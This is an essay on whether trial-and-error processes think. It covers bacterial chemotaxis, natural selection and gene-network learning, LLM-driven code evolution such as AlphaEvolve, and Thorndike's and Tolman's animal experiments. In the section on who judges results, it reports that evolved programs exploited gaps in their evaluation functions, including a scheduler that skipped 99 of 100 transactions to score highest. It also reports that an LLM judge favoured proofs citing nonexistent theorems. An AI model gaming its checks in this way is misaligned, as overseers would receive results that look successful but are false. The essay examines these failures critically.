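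Those who follow Craik would therefore say that none of these systems thinks, however well it works. Van Gelder and Brooks might accept this and reply that much of what animals and people do is of the same kind. Simon's view applies most naturally to the bacterium. Each tumble picks a new direction at random, and the cell keeps going that way longer if food is increasing. This is guided trial and error, with the nutrient level serving as the display on the lock. But the bacterium does all its trials in the water, where a bad direction wastes time and energy, and after a tumble it keeps no record of the directions it has tried.

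Wentworth's conditions may explain why a swimming bacterium needs little more than a record of the recent nutrient level. The caretaker's note had to contain the full probabilities only because the guests might ask for anything, whereas the bacterium faces much the same task from one minute to the next.

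## Natural selection: does evolution think?

An *E. coli* cell finds food by trial and error, using receptors, enzymes and flagella that natural selection produced. Natural selection is itself trial and error, carried out with whole organisms over many generations. Biologists usually call the process blind, but some now argue that it can learn from experience much as a neural network does. Philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to speak of natural selection's reasons. Whether evolution thinks matters for Craik's view, because if a process without a model can design an eye, and designing an eye counts as thinking, then thinking doesn't need a model.

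### How natural selection searches

New variants come from mutations, mostly copying errors in DNA, and in sexual species also from reshuffling the parents' genes. Mutations arise regardless of whether they would be useful. A bear in a cooling climate is no more likely to have a cub with a mutation for thick fur than a bear in a warm one. An organism carrying a new variant then has to develop, survive and reproduce. Organisms better suited to their surroundings leave more offspring on average, so their genes become more common.

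This test is very noisy. The geneticist Motoo Kimura derived the probability that a new mutation eventually spreads through a population of N animals, each with two copies of every gene:

P = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns)).

If one copy of a mutation raises its carrier's expected number of offspring by 1% (s = 0.01), the mutation has about a 2% chance of spreading through a population of 1,000. The other 98% of the time, it disappears by chance.

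Natural selection also lacks some abilities that a solver with a wiring diagram has. It can't test a variant before the variant exists. An engineer can reject a bad bridge on paper, but selection can remove a bad mutation only after at least an embryo has carried it. Selection also keeps no record of failures. A fatal mutation disappears along with its carriers, and the same mutation can arise again in the next generation.

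Natural selection also cannot normally pass through a worse design to reach a better one. Suppose the lock's display treated two switches as a pair, so that flipping either one alone lowered the number and flipping both raised it. A solver who keeps only improvements would never flip both. Small populations are a partial exception, because harmful mutations can spread in them by luck. By Kimura's formula, a mutation with s = −0.01 has practically no chance of spreading through a whole population of 1,000. In a population of ten its chance is 4%, close to the 5% chance of a mutation with no effect.

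The vertebrate eye may show this limitation. Its nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a hole in the retina, which causes a blind spot. In an octopus's eye the fibres run behind the cells, so there is no blind spot. An engineer could switch to the octopus's arrangement in a single redesign, but vertebrates would have to get there by small changes, and the eyes in between would probably see worse.

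### Eagles and telescopes

Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) also uses eyes as an example. Natural selection took millions of years to give eagles and snakes their superb vision, while humans built eyeglasses and telescopes in barely a thousand. Pearl attributes the difference in speed to a mental "blue-print" of the environment, which people can alter at will to answer "what if" questions. He dates this ability to about 40,000 years ago.

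Pearl defines precisely what such questions require. A shop's records may show that customers who buy toothpaste often buy floss. This is a probability P(y | x), the chance of y in cases where x happens to occur. To know what will happen if the shop doubles its prices, the owner needs P(y | do(x)), the chance of y when somebody makes x happen. Pearl stresses that no amount of passive records alone can supply this.

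Pearl likens natural selection to machines that only fit statistics to data. This seems a little unfair, because a mutation is a kind of intervention. Like a randomised trial, it changes something more or less at random, and the change affects how many offspring the organism has. But selection acts only on mutations that have occurred, while his "what if" questions are about actions nobody has tried. Pearl (2021) adds in *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research* that a model can also suggest which experiments are worth doing. Natural selection has no such guide, and most mutations are useless or harmful.

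It's less clear that mental models explain the speed of human invention, because humans also have culture. If the ability to ask "what if" is 40,000 years old, people had it for most of that time without making a telescope. Meanwhile they developed glassmaking, grinding tools, writing and a trade in spectacles, and each generation could build on what the last one left.

The history of the telescope gives some support to both explanations. Italian craftsmen were making eyeglasses by the end of the thirteenth century. The telescope came from Dutch spectacle makers, one of whom, Hans Lippershey, applied for a patent in 1608. Johannes Kepler explained in print how such pairs of lenses work only in 1611, so the first telescopes probably owed more to experience with lenses than to a theory of light. But when Galileo heard of the invention in 1609, he worked out that magnification depends on the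 ratio between the strengths of the two lenses. Within months his telescopes went from magnifying about three times to about twenty. This fits Pearl's account well, since Galileo could calculate what a telescope would do before building it.

Culture can also produce good designs that nobody understands. *Optimisation*, an essay on the difference between selection and prediction, gives the example of elaborate food preparation. For thousands of years, cooks in Mesoamerica boiled maize with lime or ash, which releases a vitamin that the body otherwise can't absorb. European farmers adopted maize without this technique, and many who lived on it developed pellagra. This process resembles natural selection with faster copying, since neighbours can adopt a useful habit within a year, and it can spread even if the people who lack it survive.

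Pearl's comparison therefore shows that natural selection is slow, but not that mental models alone made people fast. Comparing Galileo's few months with the spectacle makers' three centuries suits Pearl's purpose better, although the spectacle makers weren't looking for a telescope.

### Genes that work together come to vary together

Pearl assumes that natural selection has nothing like a model to guide it. In *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016), the computer scientist Richard Watson and the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry dispute this. They think that populations can acquire knowledge from past environments, and that machine learning theory explains how. In a 2015 University of Southampton press release, *Is evolution more intelligent than we thought?*, Watson called natural selection "sufficient to produce significant features of intelligent problem-solving."

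The argument concerns development, the process by which genes build a body. Genes make products that switch other genes on or off. Biologists describe these influences as a network, with a positive or negative number for the strength of each connection. Mutations can change the connections as well as the individual traits.

Suppose some environments favour long front and hind legs, scored +1 for both pairs, and others favour short legs, scored −1 for both. A gene that always lengthens the front legs helps in one environment and hurts in the other, so selection on it keeps reversing. Now suppose the hind-leg gene, with activity h, adds b × h to the length of the front legs. If b is positive, this lengthens the front legs when h is +1 and shortens them when h is −1. That is useful in both environments, so selection keeps strengthening the connection b as the environment alternates. Eventually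 a mutation in the hind-leg gene alone lengthens or shortens both pairs of legs together.

Neural networks learn in a similar way under Hebb's rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb and often summarised as "neurons that fire together wire together." The connection between two units changes in proportion to the product of their activities, which is positive when both are +1 or both are −1. *Evolutionary Connectionism* (Watson, Mills and colleagues, 2015) describes the counterpart in evolution, where the more often selection favours two genes together, the greater the advantage of a stronger connection between them.

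None of this requires foresight, because each stronger connection is beneficial in the present environment. But Watson and colleagues see an important difference from ordinary trial and error, which improves a solution directly. Learning instead improves a model of good solutions, which can then generate new solutions with the same structure. *The evolution of genetic covariance and modularity* illustrates the first step, improving the model, with simulations. In them, mutations came to affect two traits together when the traits' best values changed together, but not when they changed independently.

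### A test on unseen environments

In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) tested whether gene networks can prepare a population for environments it has never encountered. Their simulated creatures looked like insects with four body parts, including antennae and front wings. Each part had two useful forms, such as present and absent, and many useless ones in between. Eight environments each favoured a different combination of the useful forms, but the creatures evolved in only three, one after another in repeated rounds.

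The simulation follows a single genotype that stands for the population's average. One set of genes determines the embryo, and a network of connections turns the embryo into an adult. At each step the program makes small mutations, which alter the connections much more slowly than the embryo. If the mutant is fitter in the current environment it replaces the old genotype, and otherwise the program discards it. Fitness is

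f = ½(1 + P·S/N) − λc.

P is the adult's form, S is the form the environment favours, and N is the number of traits. The product P·S is largest when every trait matches, so the first term ranges from 0 for a complete mismatch to 1 for a perfect match. The second term is a penalty c for maintaining connections, multiplied by a number λ that sets its strength. To find out which forms a network tended to produce, the researchers froze its connections, generated 5,000 random embryos and looked at the adults that developed.

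Without the cost, the results depended on how often the environment changed. When it changed every two generations, development settled on a compromise that matched none of the three favoured forms. When it changed every four million generations, development kept producing the form favoured in the first environment. When it changed every 40,000 generations, development could produce all three forms and, more rarely, three others that selection had never favoured.

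But long evolution made the creatures less ready for new environments. In runs of nine million generations, with the environment changing every 20,000, the creatures' match to the full set of eight environments improved at first and then got worse, while their match to the familiar three kept improving. Machine learning researchers call this overfitting. The three environments had accidental features in common, and the network stored these along with the real regularities.

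Adding random noise to the favoured forms delayed the overfitting, and a penalty on strong connections kept it from getting worse. A penalty that eliminated unnecessary connections worked best. With its strength, λ, set to 0.22, random embryos developed into all eight forms, and the error on the full set fell to zero. The penalty had removed the connections between body parts and kept those within each part, so the parts could vary independently. At λ = 0.4 the penalty was too strong, and the network retained nothing about any environment.

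Kouvaris and colleagues then let the embryos evolve in each of the eight environments, with the connections still frozen, for up to 2,500 generations. Creatures with these sparse networks adapted significantly faster. Under the other conditions, creatures could not evolve one of the eight forms.

This is good evidence that hill-climbing without foresight can leave a population better prepared for some new environments. But the new environments only recombined familiar parts. A body part that no past environment had favoured would still have to come from unguided mutation. The researchers also had to find the right value of λ.

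In *Phenotypes to remember*, Szilágyi, Szabó, Szathmáry and colleagues (2020) point out that real gene networks also differ from standard Hebbian networks. The quantity of a gene's product can't be negative, as activities in Hebbian networks can, and a gene network must lead from a particular embryo to a particular adult. They adapted the Hebbian rule to these conditions and used it to construct networks by hand. Each extra hundred genes let a network store about two to six more developmental paths. Standard memory networks store about fourteen patterns per hundred units, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

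### A mutation-prone gene in real bacteria

Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, found that living cells can also become better at producing the right variants. For three years they made lineages of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* switch repeatedly, by mutation, between two types, one that makes cellulose and forms a mat on the surface of the liquid and one that doesn't. The experiment had four groups of eight lineages. In each round, the researchers let a lineage grow for several days, looked for a colony of the opposite type and started the next round from it. If a lineage hadn't produced one, they replaced it with a copy of a surviving lineage.

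In one group, the mutations gradually concentrated in a single regulatory gene in which a stretch of seven DNA letters had doubled. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so seven extra letters garble the rest of the gene and disable it, and losing them restores it. Repeated stretches also make copying errors more likely, so the gene switched on and off easily, and further repeats raised its mutation rate about 10,000-fold. The share of lineages that died out each round fell from 26% to 10%.

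Two other groups survived by a cruder method. They lost DNA repair genes, which raised the mutation rate throughout the genome more than 300-fold. The fourth group died out.

Barnett and colleagues write that the mutation-prone gene "appears to anticipate environmental change". They stress that it evolved only because selection acted on lineages as well as on cells. The ability to change later doesn't help a cell now, but a lineage that can't change dies out. The researchers designed the experiment so that successful lineages replaced the others. Many biologists think such conditions are rare in nature, though some disease-causing bacteria have similar genes that help them evade the immune system. The simulated insects didn't need selection among lineages, because every useful connection helped them immediately.

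### Is the model in the process or in the organisms?

If these cells and creatures contain a model, it is inside individual organisms, in the connections of a gene network or in a repeated stretch of DNA. The process of producing variants and keeping the successful ones stores nothing outside those organisms. Watson and Szathmáry could reply that development supplies the next generation's variants, so changing development also changes the process.

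That seems right, but it doesn't make the process a simulator. The gene network holds information about which traits have occurred together, in effect a guess about what sort of body will do well. It can't be used to predict what would happen to a particular body in a particular environment. Similarly, a solver who has noticed that two switches always match can flip them together without knowing how they are wired.

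Natural selection has also produced organisms that make predictions, including people, who ask Pearl's "what if" questions and have the mental blueprint that he contrasts with selection. A reader of *Optimisation* suggests that selection produces such organisms when surroundings are so complicated and variable that the easiest solution is an organism that can work things out on the spot.

*Selection vs Control* (2019), by the AI researcher Abram Demski, offers another way to compare natural selection with a thinker. What Demski calls selection is a process that can try any option, gets feedback on each one and outputs the best, as when a program tests thousands of settings for a neural network. Control is a process that takes a single path on which every step counts, as a heat-seeking missile does. A chess program does both, since it controls the course of one real game but searches through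 many possible games before each move. Demski notes that a controller with a search inside it typically has a model of its environment and searches within that model.

Demski considers natural selection an obvious case of selection, but he admits that it resembles control in running continuously instead of working towards a final output. One reader objected that it has most of the other features of control too, since the feedback is unreliable, each generation has to start from the previous one, and most possible designs are out of reach. But a population does test many variants at once, which is a feature of selection.

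Natural selection seems to be a mixed case. Like a person deliberating, it selects among many candidates, but the candidates are living organisms, and the bad ones have their full consequences in the world. A chess program tries its moves on a model, so trying a bad one has almost no consequences.

### Reasons without a reasoner

When a predator approaches, some ground-nesting birds drag a wing as if it were broken, and so lead the predator away from their chicks. Dennett spelled out the reasoning that would justify this. The chicks can't be defended, the predator will follow a bird that looks easy to catch, and a bird with a broken wing looks easy to catch. He didn't suppose that the bird reasons this way. He asked who had recognised the reason if the bird hadn't, and answered that it was Mother Nature, "That is to say: nobody." But he also held that to understand evolution fully, biologists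 have to treat it as if it were a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini thought that evolutionary theory couldn't do without such an agent, and that this was a serious fault. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. If the two traits always occur together, any creature that survives because it has one also has the other. Biologists say that selection favoured hearts for the pumping and not for the noise, but something has to make this true. As *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution* restates the argument, a breeder who had selected animals with both traits could say which one he had wanted, but nature has no intentions that could settle which trait was selected for.

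A colleague of Fodor's replied in the *London Review of Books* letters page (2007) that two traits can always occur together while only one of them causes the reproductive advantage. *Prospect*'s review of *What Darwin Got Wrong*, Fodor's book with Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, makes the same point about the heart. It accepts that selection must take the heart's pumping and its noise together or not at all, but argues that only the pumping keeps the animal alive.

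This reply seems enough to save the theory. The difference between pumping and thumping is causal. An animal whose heart pumped silently would live, and one whose heart only thumped would die, whether or not anybody knows it. But Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini were right that natural selection can't separate two traits that always occur together. A biologist can, by imagining a silent heart and asking whether the animal would live, and Pearl thinks answering this kind of question requires a model.

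von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, accepts that selection reveals patterns that physics alone would miss, but he rejects the idea that biologists must treat it as a rational agent. Mother Nature might "want" organisms that reproduce well, but her supposed beliefs do no work, because organisms that reproduce better simply become more common. It's also hard to find a goal that would make her behaviour rational. She improves predators at catching their prey and the prey at escaping. Von Bülow proposes a plainer "selection stance", which treats the process as sorting variants without attributing beliefs or a designer's skill to it.

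His point about beliefs also applies to internal models. People explain a driver's mistake by saying that he took the clutch for the brake. Biologists don't need to say that Mother Nature was mistaken about the climate, because the lag between a change in climate and a change in the population explains everything such a mistake would. If nothing in natural selection can be mistaken, then it has no internal model.

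Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, denies that evolution has a goal, but he thinks biologists often have good reason to treat an organism as if it were pursuing survival and reproduction. This works when the organism has "unity of purpose", meaning that its traits all contribute to the same overall goal. Treating an organism without that unity as a single agent would be misleading. In some fruit flies, for example, genes on the X chromosome destroy the sperm that carry a Y chromosome, which helps those genes at the expense of the fly's own reproduction. Similarly, an ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening, where a sheep may eat it and allow the parasite to complete its life cycle.

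Even when an organism has unity of purpose, its goal may exist only in the biologist's explanation. Worker honeybees eat eggs that other workers have laid, and biologists may say the bees want the queen's offspring to survive. Okasha thinks the bees want no such thing and are responding to their hormones. Their "goal" is a way of stating why the behaviour evolved. This fits the view of Virgo and colleagues that observers attribute beliefs to a system from outside, and Okasha gives a reason why some attributions work better than others.

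### Natural selection on the four-step scale

Natural selection directly produces mostly fitted responses. An eagle's lens suits the behaviour of light, but no state in the lens represents light. The mix of genes in a population is closer to a tracking state, since it changes with the environment and can lag behind it. A hare that turns white in a snowless winter has a coat suited to an earlier climate, much as the governor's arms briefly suit an earlier speed. The sparse gene networks in the simulation also capture what several environments have in common. None of these is a simulator, because nothing in the process computes the effects of a mutation that hasn't occurred.

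Craik's followers would therefore deny that evolution thinks, while allowing that some of its products do. Campbell, who believed that blind variation lies behind all thought, would see only a difference of degree between evolution and thinking. Simon took thinking to be trial and error with more or less selectivity, which suggests a way to measure that difference. A species whose development favours workable bodies searches more selectively than one whose mutations change every trait independently. Neither is nearly as selective as a human inventor. Engineers can now make evolutionary search much more selective, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaEvolve, in which a language model writes the mutations.

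## Evolutionary programs whose mutations are written by a language model

Engineers have long imitated natural selection in software. An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of candidate solutions to a problem, such as timetables or antenna designs. It copies some of them with random changes, and often combines parts of two candidates. A function then scores each new candidate, and the algorithm starts the next round from the better ones.

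On the lock with ten switches, the simplest version stores one setting, flips a random switch, and keeps the flip only if the display goes up. If five switches are wrong at the start, the first flip has a 5 in 10 chance of helping, and the chance falls to 4 in 10, 3 in 10 and so on as the setting improves. The lock opens after about 23 flips on average (2 + 2.5 + 3.3 + 5 + 10). The solver who works along the row needs eleven tries at most. Like natural selection, the algorithm keeps no record of its failures, so it often repeats them.

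Random changes work much worse on computer programs, because a program with a few random characters in it usually won't run. Engineers who wanted to evolve programs had to write mutation rules by hand. A language model trained on huge amounts of text and code can replace these rules. It reads a program and rewrites part of it, usually for a reason. *EvoMaestro* (2026) describes such edits as "deliberate and semantically meaningful", in contrast to classical mutations.

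Google DeepMind showed in 2023 that this method could produce new mathematics. Its system FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues presented in *Nature*, searched for large cap sets. These are sets of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, with no three points on a line. In eight dimensions, the grid has 6,561 points, and the largest previously known cap set contained 496. FunSearch found one with 512 by evolving a short program that builds the set, rather than evolving a list of points.

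### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

DeepMind's next system, AlphaEvolve, works on the same principle. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of proposals from small language models. By their account, AlphaEvolve can evolve files of several hundred lines and needs only thousands of proposals, from stronger models.

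The user supplies a complete program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that returns one or more scores. Novikov and colleagues illustrate the rest of the process with a program that trains an image classifier.

AlphaEvolve first draws programs from its archive. In the example, the program to improve has an average score of 0.624, and an earlier program, included for inspiration, scores 0.513. The prompt to the language model contains the code and scores of both programs and asks for a new idea. Users can add equations or research papers to the prompt.

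The model replies with an explanation and an edit. Here it explains that the network has too few layers to learn complex features, and that a penalty on large weights would reduce overfitting. The edit lists passages to find in the old code and their replacements. It increases the number of blocks of layers from three to six and switches to a training method that includes the penalty.

AlphaEvolve then applies the edit and runs the evaluation function. It can test new programs on a small problem first, so that faulty ones use little computing time. It stores the new program in the archive with its scores. The archive has to favour good programs without letting one early success crowd out everything else, so it uses ideas from algorithms that keep the best candidate of each type and that evolve several populations separately.

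### What it found

The best-known result concerns matrix multiplication, which takes up much of the computing time in AI. Multiplying two 4 × 4 grids of numbers the way taught in school takes 64 multiplications. A method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. It did this by improving a program that searches for such methods, through 15 mutations. One of them added a penalty that pushed the numbers in the solution towards whole and half values, which an exact method needs.

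Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. One problem is to fit as many equal spheres as possible around a central one so that they all touch it. In eleven dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the record from 592 to 593.

At Google, AlphaEvolve sped up a piece of code used in training the company's Gemini models by 23%, which shortened the whole training by 1%. It also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres. Let c be the share of a machine's free processing power that a job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The rule gives the machine the score

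−(c + m + m/c + c/m).

A job that takes half of the processing power and half of the memory scores −3, while one that takes 80% of the processing power and 20% of the memory scores −5.25. The rule therefore avoids machines where the job would leave plenty of memory but too little processing power to use it. It recovers about 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

### Removing one part at a time

Novikov and colleagues tested which parts of AlphaEvolve matter by running it without some of them, a procedure called ablation. On both the matrix problem and the sphere problem, they tested a version without evolution, which kept giving the language model the same initial program, and a version whose prompts contained no information about the problem. On the matrix problem, they also tested three other versions. One used only a small language model, one could change only a single function, and one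 couldn't improve its own instructions. Every version did clearly worse than the full system.

Both selection and informed variation therefore matter, but the results can't be split into a share for each, because the value of one depends on the other. Suppose a problem needs 15 improvements, and each proposal has a 1 in 20 chance of containing the next one. A system that keeps every improvement needs about 15 × 20 = 300 proposals. A system that always starts from the beginning has to get all 15 in one proposal, which would take about 20¹⁵ attempts, or 33 billion billion. Now suppose a stronger model needs only three improvements and has a 1 in 2 chance of making each. Keeping improvements takes about six proposals and starting over takes about eight, so selection helps very little.

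Novikov and colleagues didn't test the opposite extreme, evolution with random edits. It would have needed far more proposals, judging by the difference between FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, although those two systems also worked on different problems and on programs of different lengths.

Selection might help because the model sees how well each program did, or simply because it sees good programs. *DeltaEvolve* (2026) tested these separately. The model did about as well when it saw the best programs without their scores as it did with them, but its performance collapsed when it saw randomly chosen programs with their scores. The model seems to learn more from seeing good programs than from seeing scores.

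### Comparisons with repeated sampling

Novikov and colleagues' version without evolution is a weak baseline, because it has to edit a rudimentary program. A fairer baseline would be to ask the model for a complete solution many times and keep the best. Many developers skip this comparison. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 systems that evolve code for recommending and ranking, none of which had been compared with random search on an equal budget.

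Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared code evolution with two simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. They didn't have access to AlphaEvolve, so they used ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system of the same kind, and gave each method $20 per problem. Plain repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second method generates a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran, and asks for another batch. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six.

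The formulation of the problem made a bigger difference than the method. On a problem about a function and its frequencies, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a wider class of functions, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large. The prompt also affected the results. ShinkaEvolve reached the best known result for packing circles in a square in all three runs when the prompt included expert hints, but in only one of three without them.

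These results don't show that selection is useless. On the sphere problem, ShinkaEvolve reached 402 and both simple methods reached 438, far below AlphaEvolve's 593, which probably took a much larger budget. Gideoni and colleagues also ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem. The success of their second method seems to conflict with *DeltaEvolve*, since the method doesn't favour high scores. This may be because it discards programs that fail to run, which is a crude kind of selection.

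*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) reports results that favour evolution. It evolves programs that divide up a mobile network's capacity, and gives every method 64 proposals from the same small language model. Repeated prompting gained little after the first few proposals, while evolution kept improving. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, offer a way to reconcile such findings. They ran three evolutionary methods on five tasks, with 40 separate starts of 200 rounds each, and worked out how best to divide a smaller budget between starts and rounds. With a tenth of the budget on one task, one method did best with four starts of 196 rounds, and another with 36 starts of 22 rounds.

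Stronger language models may need selection less. DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus looks for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) first ran a version with an evolving archive of partial proofs, which solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A basic version, in which independent copies of the model only revised their own attempts after seeing Lean's error messages, then solved the same nine. The full version was two to five times cheaper on the two hardest problems but about twice as expensive on most of the others. It could also use a specialised proof-finding program, so the savings can't be attributed to evolution alone. With smaller language models, the basic version solved none of the nine.

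Even the basic version goes beyond repeated sampling, because each copy learns from its errors. More recent systems keep this feedback and change other parts. *Relay, Don't Route* (2026) passes a population between cheap and strong models, and got the highest average score in 11 of 12 settings. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, November 2026) describes teams of agents that improve algorithms for quantum computers.

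### The proposer, the loop or the whole system

If AlphaEvolve thinks, the most obvious place for that thinking to happen is the language model. In the image example, the model diagnosed a weakness and predicted, before any test, that extra layers would help. This resembles thought as Craik described it. The smaller models' failure on the Erdős problems also suggests that checking, however extensive, cannot make up for poor proposals. But the explanation that comes with an edit may not describe how the model produced it. Adding layers and a weight penalty is also standard advice, which a model could repeat without predicting anything. Whether language models contain a model of the world is a separate dispute, discussed below.

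Campbell would look at the loop, because variation and selection happen there. The improved search program for matrices took 15 mutations to assemble, and no single proposal contained it. But the loop has six simple steps: draw programs, write the prompt, query the model, apply the edit, run the test and store the result. None of these steps involves knowledge of matrices or data centres. As with natural selection, most of what makes the search clever is in what the loop works on.

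Attributing the thinking to the whole system fits how we treat human thinkers. Someone working on a proof has ideas, rejects most of them and returns to an old one a week later, and it would be odd to ask which of these steps was the thinking. Simon's mixture of trial and error and selectivity describes the combination well, and the drop from millions of proposals to thousands shows selectivity increasing. The whole system seems the most reasonable answer, but it includes the evaluation function, which people wrote.

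### Who judges the results?

A thinker normally has to judge whether an idea is good. AlphaEvolve leaves this to the evaluation function, and Novikov and colleagues name the need for an automatic evaluator as its main limitation. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, users supply both working code and the measures of success. A critic could say that people do the hardest part of the thinking before the search begins. The twentyfold improvement that Gideoni and colleagues got by rewriting a problem supports this, because people did the rewriting.

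One of Oved and colleagues' tasks was to schedule 100 database transactions to finish as quickly as possible. The evaluation function checked that no transaction appeared twice, but not that all of them appeared. The best-scoring program scheduled one transaction, skipped the other 99, and scored about four times as high as any earlier result. Anyone who understood the task would have rejected it. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), which evolves ways of saving memory in language models, reports two exploits of a single gap in its checks.

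One reply is that people rely on outside tests too. Mathematicians make mistakes that a proof checker would catch, and engineers load-test a bridge before opening it. But a person can also notice that a test is faulty, which nothing in the scheduling system did.

Another reply is to use language models as judges. Tsoukalas and colleagues had to do this because Lean only checks whether a proof is complete, so it can't rank unfinished proofs. A cheaper model compared the attempts for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the system turned its verdicts into chess-style ratings. The researchers later examined the top-rated attempts at problems the system had failed to solve. Many had moved the whole difficulty into one unproved step that restated the problem, and others relied on published theorems that didn't exist. Only Lean kept these attempts from counting as proofs. This is evidence against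 that particular judge rather than against the idea, since a stronger model might have detected the flaws.

### Does AlphaEvolve contain a simulator?

The rule for assigning jobs is a fitted response. It suits Google's data centres, but it contains no record of them and makes no predictions. The archive's scores are closer to tracking states, because they represent how good each program is and can be wrong. For example, the scheduler that skipped 99 transactions had a wrong score.

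Whether AlphaEvolve has a simulator depends on the task. For the data centres, the evaluation function ran each candidate rule in a simulation built from records of past jobs, so Google could see what a bad rule would do without using it on real machines. This simulation counts as a simulator, and on Dennett's tower it would make the whole system Popperian. Craik's followers might object that the simulation belongs to the engineers who built it. As Virgo and colleagues point out for simpler agents, the answer depends on where an observer draws the system's boundary.

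AlphaEvolve worked on the code for training Gemini without a simulation. It ran each candidate on the actual chips and measured the time, much as Brooks's robots sensed the world directly instead of consulting a map. A slow candidate wastes only a little time, whereas a bad rule in a working data centre could disrupt many jobs. In mathematics, the difference between a simulated test and a real one hardly matters, because a cap set is valid wherever a computer checks it.

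AlphaEvolve has no self-model. It has improved the training of the language models it runs on, but nothing in its evolutionary loop represents what those models can do.

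## Rats in mazes: habit and mental map

Natural selection works by trial and error on organisms, and AlphaEvolve does the same with programs. An animal can also learn by trial and error during its lifetime, by trying different movements. For much of the twentieth century, psychologists argued about whether animals learn in any other way. One side thought a rat in a maze learns a habit for each junction, while the other thought it learns a map and uses it to choose a route.

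### Cats in puzzle boxes

The habit theory grew out of the experiments in Edward Thorndike's *Animal Intelligence* (1898). Thorndike, then a graduate student, distrusted stories about clever pets because, he wrote, people report the dog that finds its way from Brooklyn to Yonkers but not the hundreds that get lost. So he shut hungry cats in wooden boxes, with food in sight outside, and timed how long they took to get out. Each box opened when the cat did something simple, such as pulling a wire loop or pressing a lever.

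A typical cat clawed, bit and squeezed at everything it could reach, sometimes for ten minutes, until it happened to make the movement that let it out. Cat number 12 took 160 seconds to escape the first time, then 30, 90 and 60. It never took more than ten seconds in the last eight of its 24 trials. Thorndike concluded that the pleasure of success "stamped in" the movement that worked, while the other movements gradually disappeared.

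Thorndike's 1911 edition of *Animal Intelligence* made this into a general rule, the law of effect. Satisfaction that closely follows a response strengthens the response's connection to the situation and makes it more likely to recur there, while discomfort weakens the connection. The connection runs from the situation to the response. Food strengthens it but isn't part of it, so a cat can pull the loop without knowing that this leads to food.

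Thorndike thought his timings showed "the absence of reasoning". He argued that after a cat had worked out how to open a box, it should have opened it immediately every time, but he never saw such a sudden change with a complicated mechanism. In a box with a thumb latch, one cat escaped six times, once in only 50 seconds, and then failed four times in a row, with the final trial lasting an hour. Watching others didn't help. One dog definitely saw another dog escape from a box 66 times and still couldn't get out.

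This is good evidence that the cats didn't understand the boxes, but some boxes had little in them that a cat could understand. In one, the string from the loop to the bolt ran outside, where the cat couldn't see it. In another, the cat got out only when it licked itself. A person would also have needed trial and error to escape these boxes. Slow learning doesn't rule out a model either, since an animal might build one slowly.

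### Rats that learned without food

The psychologists Clark Hull and Kenneth Spence developed Thorndike's idea into a detailed theory of connections between stimulus and response (S-R theory). Hull hoped to calculate the exact probability of each response from quantities such as habit strength, drive and incentive, according to *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* (2024), a memoir of the field. Their main opponent was Edward Tolman. *Place vs. Response Learning* (2021) reports that he told a class that S-R theory needed an O for "organism" in the middle and a B for "behavior" at the end, and so called it the "SOB" theory.

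In 1930 Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats through a maze with 14 junctions, once a day. Swinging doors and curtains kept the rats from seeing further than the next short stretch. One group found food at the end every day, and another never did. A third group found none for ten days, and then found food at the end of the maze on day 11. UCF's *Psych in Real Life*, an online textbook from the University of Central Florida, gives approximate error counts:

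| Average wrong turns | Day 1 | Day 11 | Day 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food every day | 30 | 8 | 5 |
| Food from day 11 | 30 | 16 | 5 |
| Never any food | 30 | 16 | 16 |

The third group first found food at the end of its run on day 11, so day 12 was its first chance to use the discovery. That day it caught up with rats that had eaten in the maze eleven times. Tolman concluded that the third group had been learning the maze all along but had lacked a reason to show it. Psychologists call this latent learning.

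In *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men* (1948), Tolman gave his theory its best-known name and argued that a rat forms something like a map of its surroundings. In one experiment he described, rats learned a roundabout route to food. The researchers then blocked the route and offered many new paths that fanned out in different directions. More rats (36%) chose the path that led almost straight to where the food had been than chose any other. This suggests that the rats knew the direction of the food as well as the turns, but a lamp had been shining near the food, and they may have just headed for it.

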